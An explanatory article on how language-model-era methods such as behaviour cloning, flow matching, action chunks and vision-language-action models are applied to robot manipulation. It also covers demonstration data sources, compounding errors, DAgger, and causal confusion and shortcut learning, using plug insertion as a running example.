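# General-purpose robots: how language-model methods reached the physical world, and what this means for safety

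## What a general-purpose robot is, and why manipulation has been hard

A general-purpose robot is one that people can give many different tasks in ordinary language, in places nobody programmed it for. Someone might ask it to clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, then find a phone charger and plug it in. Both jobs are mostly manipulation, which means moving and changing objects with an arm, a gripper or a hand. Roboticists have long wanted such a machine but have mostly built narrower ones. In a 2023 survey of the field, *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models*, Hu, Xie and colleagues observe that most robots had been designed for specific tasks, trained on specific datasets and used in specific surroundings. These robots performed badly when conditions differed from those their builders had prepared for.

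The industrial robot is the most successful narrow machine. The International Organization for Standardization defines it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", a definition that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, repeats in *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). "Multipurpose" here means only that an engineer can reprogram the arm for another job. Until someone does, the arm typically repeats the same motions in the same place, while conveyors and clamps position each part at the same spot and angle.

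IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. By comparison, about 7,000 humanoids were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to an IFR figure relayed by Таралеж in *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Handling objects and tending other machines is already the most common job for new industrial robots, accounting for 59% of them, compared with 16% for welding and soldering, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. Factory robots can handle objects largely because people have arranged the surroundings so that very little varies, and a general-purpose robot has to work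 without that arrangement.

### Joints, sensors and the control loop

A robot arm is a chain of rigid parts connected by motorised joints. Each independent way an object can move is a degree of freedom. A loose rigid object has six, because it can shift along three directions and turn about three axes. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to bring its gripper to any point within reach at any angle. *PVI* (2026), a paper on feeding extra visual information to robot controllers, describes the whole posture of its two-armed robot with fourteen numbers: six joint positions and one gripper opening for each arm.

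One number is enough for the gripper because its two fingers only open and close. A hand with several jointed fingers can do more, such as turning a key around without putting it down, but each finger adds joints to control and points of contact with the object. *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation* (2025), another survey, found that these many contact points make the mechanics more complex, and that research still concentrated on two-fingered grippers.

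Cameras are the main sensors. The *PVI* robot has one facing the scene and one on each wrist. Robots also measure their own joint positions (proprioception), and some have depth cameras, microphones, or force and touch sensors. In a *Tactile Beyond Pixels* (2025) experiment, a robot hand pushed a plug into a power strip using a wrist camera and touch-sensing tips on its thumb, index and middle fingers.

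A robot's controller runs in a loop. It reads the sensors, computes the next movement, sends it to the joints and reads the sensors again. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the robot ran at 50 steps a second with fourteen numbers per step. The tasks took between 30 and 120 seconds, so a single job such as plugging in a cable required 1,500 to 6,000 steps, or some 21,000 to 84,000 numbers. The large neural network in the controller is too slow to run at every step, so it outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, in this case 50 steps covering one second. The robot might carry out the first 20 steps before the network processes new camera images, so it moves for 0.4 seconds at a time without visual correction from the network.

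A policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

f(xₜ, c) → yₜ

where xₜ is what the sensors report at time t, c is the context, such as the instruction "plug in the charger", and yₜ is the output, for example a target position for the gripper. A factory program that replays a fixed path is roughly the special case in which y depends on the clock and x hardly matters. For a general-purpose robot x and c can be almost anything, and nobody knows how to write that function out by hand. Researchers train a neural network to approximate it, which means adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs on a large set of examples come close to the right ones.

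Pretraining is a long first round of such training on broad data, before any training for a particular job. A language model is a network pretrained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions and write computer code. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can name the objects in a photograph or describe where the charger lies. It usually outputs text, which can't move an arm by itself. The policy that Xu and colleagues started from contains a vision-language model, which processes the camera images and the instruction, and another network, which turns the result into movements.

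### Putting a plug in a socket

Several laboratories use the same household job as a test: pick up a charger and push it into a power strip. A person does it while talking about something else. In *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) it is a two-part task, a grasp followed by an insertion, with the plug starting in a slightly different position each time. Broken down further, it makes these demands:

1. *Finding the plug.* A camera delivers pixels, and the arm needs a position in space. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *HexaShell*, a system through which a language model controls robot arms by writing code, put the accuracy that every motion requires at about a centimetre and note that vision-language models judge such distances poorly. Their system therefore calculates positions geometrically, by comparing an object's outline in several camera views. Where it has only one view and no depth camera,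 it cannot measure the object's height.

2. *Grasping it.* The fingers must close on two opposite sides and leave the prongs clear. After a bad position estimate, the gripper may knock the object over, push it away, hold it insecurely or miss it altogether, as *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions* (2021) records. Neighbouring objects can block the fingers. And a grasp that is fine for lifting may be useless for inserting, in which case the robot has to take hold of the plug again in another way.

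3. *Carrying and turning it.* The plug must not shift between the fingers, though its cable drags on it and the fingers hide part of it from the cameras. Slipping grasps caused most of the failures that remained in Gao and colleagues' system after they had given it written guidance for each task.

4. *Lining it up.* Both position and angle have to be right, and Xu and colleagues point out that the prongs and the socket are not always in clear view at this moment. Angles are unforgiving because distance magnifies them. In their screwdriving task the tool's tip is 10 cm from the grip, so one degree of rotation at the gripper moves the tip by about 1.7 mm, when the job needs sub-millimetre alignment. For a plug with prongs that end 3 cm beyond the fingers, one degree is about half a millimetre.

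5. *Pushing it in.* Here the robot has to press against something that resists. Xu and colleagues describe the similar case of an Ethernet connector: a slight tilt or a hesitant push typically leaves it caught on the housing. Before extra practice their policy often probed, approaching the port, backing off, adjusting and trying again, sometimes several times over.

6. *Knowing when to stop.* "Plug in the charger" does not specify how deep the plug must sit. A person feels it seat. A robot needs some measurable test of completion, and needs it before it lets go.

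Errors accumulate over the stages of a task. If a robot gets each of six stages right 95% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes the job in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of attempts. To complete 94% of attempts, it would need to get each stage right 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect on their robot. It succeeded less often when it did a whole task than when they started it just before the hardest part, because errors from grasping and lifting carried over.

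Success rates also need careful reading for this reason. A success rate is the share of attempts at a task that meet a stated test of completion, but "plug insertion" can refer to quite different tasks. In *Tactile Beyond Pixels*, the hand already held the plug at the start, the socket stayed in one place, and the arm's starting point varied within a box of 5 by 5 by 2 cm. This setup is sensible for studying touch, but it leaves out the first two stages and nearly all of the third.

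### Why programming did not get there

For a long time, engineers wrote a program for each of those stages. According to Hu and colleagues, the classical methods require a map of the surroundings, the state of every object the robot will touch, and a mathematical model of how the robot and the world respond to each action. Engineers build these models for one environment or task and often have to rebuild them when something changes. Sometimes an adequate model is too expensive or impossible to build.

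The models are weakest when objects touch. While a plug is in the air, its motion can be worked out from geometry. Once a prong touches plastic, its motion also depends on friction, the exact angle, and the stiffness of the springs inside the socket, none of which a camera image shows. Small differences can then have large effects, since a plug that is a fraction of a degree off may slide in or jam. Gao and colleagues list parameters that only contact reveals among the things their general tools could not supply.

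Soft materials are harder to manipulate than rigid ones. Six numbers are enough to give the position and orientation of a rigid plug, but no short list of numbers can describe how its cable is arranged. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) says a soft object has effectively infinite degrees of freedom, because the distances between its points can change. *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) still lists coping with different types of soft object among the main unsolved problems.

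*Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026) reports results for one robot arm that practised five fiddly jobs. At an early point in its practice, the arm succeeded at 80% of key insertions, 78% of power plugs, 68% of USB plugs, 65% of cable routings and 40% of needle threadings. The low rate for thread is consistent with soft objects being harder to handle. But the arm did almost as well with the cable as with the rigid USB plug, so softness can't be the only difficulty, and tight clearances probably matter as much.

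Sensors also capture some surfaces badly, glass being the standard example, and some objects have awkward shapes, like the finger rings of a pair of scissors. The problem underlying all of these is variety. A programmer can write rules for any one plug, socket and table, but homes contain an open-ended number of them, and rules written for the cases seen so far tend to fail on the next one.

More programming effort does not necessarily fix this, as Gao and colleagues found when they had an AI agent do the programming. Over 769 rounds of revision, the agent wrote about 78,000 lines of task-specific tools for RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks. When the team froze the code and ran it again, the code passed only 36% of the episodes the agent had used to develop it.

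### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but that seeing and moving about as well as a one-year-old was very hard for them and perhaps impossible. A few years later, in the essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives an everyday example. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in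 a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had a very long time to make perception and movement efficient and mostly unconscious, whereas abstract thought is recent and seems difficult only because people are not yet good at it. Whether or not this evolutionary explanation is right, unconscious skills are hard to program. Someone who has just plugged in a charger can't say how hard they pushed or how they knew to tilt it, so they can't write it down as a rule.

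The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested the claim. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each scored for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers talk about the tasks that interest them, which are mostly the ones where people and machines differ. They leave out tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If enough of these are left out, the tasks that remain will suggest that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa, whether or not that is true in general. Narayanan also thinks the paradox gives people false comfort about robots by encouraging them to assume that progress must be slow. Computer vision was a favourite example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning suddenly improved object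 recognition around 2012.

The objection seems right about the paradox as a forecasting tool. But the plug is still hard to insert, because friction, soft cables and endless variety cause trouble whatever one thinks of evolution. Those difficulties explain why hand-written programs failed, but we can't infer from them how well a trained policy will do. People had also failed to write down the rules of language, and large networks pretrained on huge collections of text later succeeded without them. Robots have no comparable store of recorded movement to train on, which may or may not prove decisive.

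One question is whether robot skill is now developing as language models did, with general training replacing task-by-task engineering and ability rising quickly as a result. The other is what would become unsafe if it did, since a controller's mistake or a malicious instruction can move a knife or a full kettle near people.

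## How robots learn by copying human actions

Most recent general-purpose robot policies began by copying people. *LDA-1B* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier robot models, all of which relied at least partly on behaviour cloning, which means training a network to output the action a person took in the same situation. The method dates from the 1980s and has three steps. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates all three with ALOHA, a pair of robot arms the team built for under $20,000.

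1. *Record.* A person holds two small "leader" arms and moves them by hand, while two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles and do the task. Fifty times a second, a computer saves an observation (images from four cameras and the followers' joint positions) and an action (the leaders' joint positions). The action comes from the leaders because of force. When the operator presses a battery into its slot, the follower stops against the plastic but the leader travels slightly further, and the gap between them determines how hard the motors push. A robot that copied the follower's positions would touch the battery without pressing it in.

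2. *Train.* Fifty demonstrations of one task take about ten minutes, which at 50 steps a second gives some 30,000 pairs of observation and action. A computer then adjusts the network to make its outputs match the recorded actions.

3. *Run.* The person lets go. The network receives the live images and joint positions and outputs the joint positions that the operator would probably have chosen next, and the motors move to them. After this training, ALOHA could slot in a battery or open a small lidded cup in 80–90% of attempts.

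In the training step, a loss function measures how far the network is from the demonstrations. The classic choice is the squared error, which Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give in a form equivalent to this:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Here N is the number of recorded pairs and i counts through them. oᵢ is an observation, including the instruction if there is one, and aᵢ is the action the person took. π is the policy, θ is all the network's adjustable numbers, and π(oᵢ; θ) is the action the network outputs for that observation. The double bars give the distance between two lists of numbers, so L is the squared distance between the network's action and the person's, averaged over all the pairs. Training changes θ in small steps that reduce L, which does not measure whether the battery ends up in the slot.

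In practice, *a* is usually an action chunk. Zhao and colleagues' network outputs the next *k* joint targets at once, which cuts the number of predictions in a task by a factor of *k* and gives small errors fewer chances to accumulate. Chunks also help with pauses. If an operator stops for half a second, the images hardly change, so a policy that predicts one step at a time can't distinguish the start of the pause from its end. A chunk can include both the pause and the movement after it.

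### The trouble with averages

Suppose a robot has to reach past a cup. Half the demonstrators passed 10 cm to its left and half passed 10 cm to its right, starting from the same position. Call left negative and right positive, and let x be the network's output. The expected squared error is

½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

This loss is smallest at x = 0, where the cup is. The collision course has a loss of 100 and each of the safe paths has a loss of 200, so training favours a path that no demonstrator took. In general, the output that minimises squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions. Having more demonstrations doesn't help, and an uneven split may not either. If 70% of people pass on the left, the mean is 4 cm left of the cup's centre, where the gripper probably still hits it.

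Two methods borrowed from image generators, diffusion and flow matching, avoid this by making the output depend on a random starting point as well as on the observation. Flow matching is the simpler to write down. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of pure random noise ε of the same size, then blends them:

X = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The number τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real demonstration). As τ increases, X moves in a straight line from ε to A, and its velocity along that line is A − ε. The network v sees the blend, τ and the observation, and has to predict the velocity. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, use essentially this loss:

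L(θ) = E ‖v(X, τ, o; θ) − (A − ε)‖²

E means the average over demonstrations, random noise and values of τ. To produce a movement, the robot's computer draws fresh noise for X and repeats

X ← X + δ · v(X, τ, o; θ)

increasing τ by the step size δ each time until it reaches 1. Yu and colleagues use four steps, so δ is 0.25, to generate chunks of 16 or 30 robot movements. The policy in *π0* (2024) takes ten steps to generate a chunk of 50 movements with up to 18 numbers each, so it refines 900 numbers together. The large network that processes the images runs only once per chunk, and a smaller one does the refining.

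In the cup example, the random starting point determines which side the robot passes on. If the network has learned the velocities perfectly and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, a start 5 cm to the right of the cup moves in four steps to 3.75, 3.05, 4.25 and finally 10.0 cm, a safe pass on the right. A start 5 cm to the left ends 10 cm to the left. During the first two steps, the position is still mostly random and either side remains likely, so the average velocity points towards the cup. Later, a position slightly to the right almost certainly belongs to a path that ends on the right, so the average velocity points there. *MARS Policy* (2026) explains more generally that flow matching averages velocities just as the older method averages actions, but the random start lets it follow different paths.

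Four steps are a little coarse. In this example, about 4% of starts are within half a centimetre of the middle, and these still end less than 5 cm from the cup's centre. With ten steps that almost never happens, but each extra step takes time while the robot is moving.

Diffusion works similarly, except that the network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted action and removes it bit by bit. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a robot that had to push a T-shaped block and could go round it either way. The policy went left on some runs and right on others, but kept to one side within each run. Generating whole chunks helped here too, because a policy that generates each small movement separately can switch sides halfway and jitter. Across 15 tasks, the method beat earlier ones by an average of 46.9%.

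### Is choosing a path why these methods work?

The standard explanation for diffusion's success became that it can handle several valid paths, and *Hyper-DP3* (2026) still gives it. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation and found little support for it. They trained the networks used for flow matching with plain squared error instead, and compared the two methods on 28 benchmarks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as insertion. Earlier comparisons had often also given the newer method a better network.

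Pan and colleagues also drew many actions from a trained flow policy at the point where going left or right round the T-shaped block is equally good. The actions formed a single cluster on one side. When the robot executed the average of 64 sampled actions instead of a single one, success fell only from 97% to 95%. If half of the samples had gone each way, the average would have pointed straight at the block. A simpler policy with two refinement steps and no randomness at run time did about as well as full flow matching. They conclude that the benefit comes from refining an answer in several trained steps, with some noise added during training.

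*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports a similar collapse in diffusion policies trained ten times on the same block task. Although every batch of examples contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise pushes, each policy could end up pushing almost always in one direction, and that direction differed between training runs.

Averaging the left and right paths around the cup would send the arm into it, but this probably happens less often than textbook accounts suggest. Once a demonstrator's arm has moved a centimetre to the left, the images differ from those of someone going right, so even a plain network can output a different action for each. Settling on one side is also harmless unless that side is blocked, in which case a policy that had kept both options would be useful.

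### Where the demonstrations come from

**Teleoperation**, in which a person controls the robot remotely, gives the cleanest data. Operators may use leader arms, as with ALOHA, virtual-reality controllers or motion-capture suits, according to *EgoLive* (2026). The data is recorded on the same robot the policy will control, so it contains the inputs the policy will receive and the actions it must output, including exact joint positions. It usually lacks touch data, and ALOHA's recordings capture force only indirectly, as the difference between the positions of the leader and follower arms.

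Teleoperation is also slow. In the set-up described in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), it took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), which argues for generating the data in simulation instead, estimates the labour alone at about $290 per usable hour in North America, with a range of $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions. A Chinese supplier quoted the same team about $117 an hour for the full service. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) reports that China has more than 40 state-owned centres where people operate robots through virtual-reality headsets. Every extra hour still needs a robot, an operator and a prepared scene, so the cost of a dataset rises in proportion to its size.

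**Hand-held grippers** let people record demonstrations without a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) fixed a GoPro camera to a 3D-printed gripper with a trigger. The gripper cost $73, and the camera and accessories cost $298. A person can carry the device into any kitchen and use it to do a task. Software works out the gripper's position and angle from the video and the camera's motion sensors, and markers on the fingers show how far they are open. The robot later uses the same fingers and camera, mounted in the same position, so its images look almost identical to the training images.

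There are no joint positions to record because there is no arm. Chi and colleagues discard any movement that the intended robot couldn't make. They also have to allow for delay. Image and movement line up exactly in the recording, but a robot's cameras, network and motors can each lag by up to hundreds of milliseconds, so the software sends commands early. The only record of grip force is how far the soft fingers bend. *TouchGuide* (2026) describes a $720 version with touch sensors, and finds that tracking position by camera alone produced frequent outliers, which matter most in fine work.

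No hourly price is available for this method, but it can collect data at large scale. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used the largest collection, with more than 100,000 hours of recordings, ten times the roughly 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations used for *π0*. The Xiaomi team still needed over 10,000 hours of further data to adapt the policy from hand-held grippers to real robots. The method also can't capture everything a whole hand does, because the gripper has only two fingers.

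**Motion capture** records the positions of a person's joints as they move. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) used a portable virtual-reality kit to track 24 points on the body and 26 on each hand, while a camera worn by the person recorded video. It collected demonstrations about twice as fast as teleoperation. However, the joint positions are those of a human rather than a robot, and ordinary tracking doesn't record force. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that turns real homes into recording spaces and also captures touch, sound and the motion of objects. *AoE* (2026) estimates that headsets or gloves cost over $2,000 per person, compared with more than $50,000 for an industrial teleoperation set-up.

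**First-person video** needs only a camera on someone's head. The Los Angeles Times article reported pay of $80 for two hours of footage, and The Free Press' *I Lent My Apartment to an AI Company* reported around $30 an hour for cleaners and a cook. A usable hour costs more than these recording wages. The founder of one annotation company told Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, that only about half of the submitted footage was usable. At $40 an hour, that would mean about $80 per usable hour before any labelling, still well below the North American figure for teleoperation.

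Yang describes a company that receives more than 160,000 hours of training data a month from about 4,000 people. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that by November another firm, Memories.ai, put its first-month total at over a million hours.

Such footage contains no recorded actions, forces or robot joints, so it lacks nearly everything a policy has to output. Fingers disappear behind the object they hold, often at the moment of contact, and the camera moves whenever the person's head does. Shao reports that some buyers also ask for wrist cameras, to see exactly when a hand touches something.

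Training on first-person recordings of people can compete with teleoperation when time for collecting data is short. In *HumanEgo* (2026), researchers spent 30 minutes collecting demonstrations of serving bread. A policy trained only on human recordings succeeded in 95% of 40 attempts, compared with 65% for one trained only on teleoperation. Policies trained on a mixture had success rates in between. This result covers only one task, which sounds easy. *EgoLoAF* (2026) trained a walking humanoid on four longer tasks, using the same amount of footage from each source. The mean scores were nearly equal, at 73.1 for human demonstrations and 74.4 for teleoperation. However, the policy trained on human demonstrations had extra information about how hands and objects should meet, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

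### From a human body to a robot body

Before a robot can copy a hand movement from a video, software has to recover the hand's motion in three dimensions. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. One network estimates the position of the wrist and finger joints in each image. A separate calculation tracks the camera's motion, because a still hand appears to move when the person wearing the camera turns their head. Depth is also hard to estimate from a single camera, and any error in it carries over into the estimated actions that the robot later copies.

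The images also need converting, because a policy trained on pictures of human hands will be given pictures of robot hands when it runs. One solution is to erase the person's arm from the video and replace it with a computer-generated robot arm. Wang and colleagues warn that erasing the arm can also alter the object being handled, including the part the fingers touch.

Then comes retargeting, the translation of the movement itself. For a two-fingered gripper it can be simple. Lyu and colleagues describe every body, human or robot, by the motion of its wrist plus the state of its fingers, which for a gripper is just the width of the opening. Hands with fingers are harder. Human and robot hands have different bone lengths, joints and thumbs, as *Teleopit* (2026) notes, so copying each joint angle would put the fingertips in the wrong places. Most methods match the shape of the hand instead.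 For each video frame t, *Kinematic-Tactile Aligned Dexterous Retargeting with Contact Wrench Space Alignment* (2026) finds the robot's joint positions q that minimise

Σᵢ ‖α vᵢ − φᵢ(q)‖² + λ ‖q − qₜ₋₁‖²

while keeping every joint within its limits. Each vᵢ is an arrow measured on the human hand, and φᵢ(q) is the matching arrow on the robot hand when its joints are at q. A typical set, which *Human2Dex* (2026) uses for one of its hands, has fifteen arrows: five from the wrist to the fingertips and ten between pairs of fingertips. α corrects for hand size. The second term penalises sudden jumps from the previous frame's joint positions qₜ₋₁, and λ sets how strongly.

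The size correction rescales the hand but not the object. If someone holds a 6 cm cup and the robot's hand is 20% larger, the formula places the robot's fingertips 7.2 cm apart, too wide to touch the cup. A teleoperator would see this and close their hand a little more. No one makes that adjustment when software converts a recording, so *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) matches the fingertips' actual positions in space instead. *Teleopit* compares the directions of the finger segments, which needs no size factor, and adds a term that pulls two fingertips together when the person pinches.

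Even correctly placed fingertips may fail to hold an object. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) therefore runs a second pass that accounts for the object's three-dimensional shape. Other methods in the survey by Wang and colleagues test the motion in a physics simulator and adjust it until the simulated robot can carry it out. But the simulator needs values for weight and friction, which the video doesn't provide. If the real cup is heavier or more slippery than the simulated one, the robot can still drop it, even using a motion that worked in simulation.

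## How copying goes wrong, and what practice corrects

Demonstrations cover only the situations that the demonstrators got into. When the robot runs, its own movements determine what its cameras record next. A slightly crooked grasp leaves the plug at an angle that no demonstrator produced. The policy has no example of what to do there, so its next movement is likely to be worse. This difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called distribution shift, and here the policy's own actions cause it.

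### How fast errors accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (completely wrong). In situations that the demonstrators visited, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. At worst the robot never gets back on track, so it pays the full cost for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Rounding the probability up to ε and adding over all t gives

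expected extra cost ≤ Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell's theorem has the same form, with a slightly looser limit of T²ε.

Let ε be 0.001 and T be 500, which is ten seconds of movement at 50 steps a second. The quadratic limit is 0.001 × 500² = 250 wrong steps, or half the task. If the number of wrong steps grew only in proportion to T, it would be 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 per run. A robot that never recovers from its first mistake wastes about 107 steps on average, which is below the limit because 61% of runs contain no mistake. If the task lasts 20 seconds, the limit rises to 1,000, which is every step in the task, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

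Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

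The policy now has examples of what to do after its own mistakes, so the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares the robot with a team in which the robot takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. Each time the robot takes over one more step from the expert, the expected cost rises by at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step. Adding these increases over T steps gives uTε.

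If u is 1, the example comes to 0.5. If the expert needs 20 steps to repair a mistake, it comes to at most 10. But no expert can undo a dropped glass. For mistakes like that, u can be as large as T, so the growth is quadratic again.

DAgger is awkward to use on a real arm because someone has to let a half-trained policy move the hardware, then give the fourteen joint and gripper values they would have chosen at each moment. Ross and colleagues tested it on two video games, where a crash does no physical damage.

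### Why smooth movement is harder to copy than text

Later work moved the limits in both directions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs problems in which even an expert who answers questions during training cannot improve on plain copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) is more encouraging. It trains the policy by maximising the probability it gives to the expert's actions, as language models do with the next word, and proves for a deterministic expert that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

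D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

D measures how much the robot's whole runs differ from the expert's, |Π| is the number of policies training chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The task length T does not appear in the formula, so a longer task need not mean more error.

That result depends on matching the expert's choices exactly, which is possible with words or chess moves. A joint angle is continuous, so a network can only come close to it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and consistent and the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two different systems, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. The policy doesn't know which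 system it is in, so in one of them its corrections make the errors worse.

A position error of 0.1 mm that grows by 1% a step reaches about 14.5 mm after 500 steps, enough to miss a socket completely. If it shrinks by 1% a step instead, it falls below 0.001 mm.

The proof covers the worst case for smooth policies that choose one action at a time, and popular robot methods partly avoid it. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of these difficult systems, diffusion did better than plain squared-error copying, and action chunks helped further. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth in errors when the system is stable without the policy's feedback. An arm whose motors track position commands is roughly such a system.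 During a chunk, the policy doesn't respond to its own errors, so it can't amplify them.

For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add random disturbances during the expert's demonstrations so that the recordings include corrections. In simulated walking and running tasks, this did about as well as repeatedly consulting an expert, or better. The expert therefore doesn't have to watch the robot's own runs, which DAgger requires, if the demonstrations include enough small recoveries. But small disturbances around a good path don't cover larger failures, such as a dropped cup. A long chunk is also a drawback if someone reaches into the robot's way halfway through it.

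### Copying what went with the action

A policy can also match the demonstrator's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it brakes only when the light is already on. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to rely on the road and the pedestrians, and it drives properly. The paper calls this failure causal confusion, meaning that the policy relies on something that accompanies the action but does not cause it.

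Their clearest figures come from an earlier experiment in which other researchers tested two networks in a realistic driving game. Only one network had access to the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert's actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

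The network that predicted the human driver better had almost twice as many collisions. Developers therefore can't rule out causal confusion by testing a policy on held-back demonstrations, because the misleading clue predicts the demonstrator's actions just as well there. They have to let the policy act. To fix the problem, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that can use or ignore any combination of its inputs, then found the right combination by running the network or by asking an expert about situations where the combinations lead to different actions.

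The most common misleading clue may be the robot's own previous movement. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a policy that repeats this movement a copycat. At 50 steps a second, two successive actions are nearly identical, so repeating the last one gives a very low training loss. But the copycat fails at the few moments when the movement has to change, such as when the robot has to stop.

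### Shortcuts and bad habits

Shortcuts of this kind occur in current robot policies, including vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a model pretrained on images and text. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The policies' training data, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million recorded episodes, but it combines collections from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. The look of the scene was enough to identify the collection, which largely determined the task.

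Xing and colleagues calculate how strong such a clue is. Take two equally large collections with no tasks and no backgrounds in common. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the link between background and task is

4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, in bits, of the tasks and backgrounds inside each collection. With one task and one background in each, C is 0 and the background gives the task away completely. With eight tasks and eight backgrounds in each, freely combined, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. Extra hours of recording in the same room leave C where it was.

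Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested this on a physical pair of robot arms instructed to put a cup on the left or the right. In the demonstrations for the left, the cup was purple and a blue towel lay in the background. In those for the right, the cup was green and there was no towel. One policy succeeded in every trial that kept these pairings and attempted the wrong task in every trial that swapped them. SmolVLA, a similar policy with a newer vision-language model, succeeded in 47.5% of the swapped trials and attempted the wrong task in 27.5%. Both policies learned from the same data, so the data alone don't determine how much a policy relies on a shortcut.

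Their remedy adds a small network that predicts the task from the images alone, and trains the image processing to make those predictions fail. The instruction then becomes the easier way for the robot to identify the task. Success in the swapped trials rose to 100% and 92.5%. The remedy was less reliable on larger policies in simulation. For π0.5, a successor to π0, it failed in one of three training runs and cut success on the familiar pairings from 66% to 45%. All the tests involved only two tasks.

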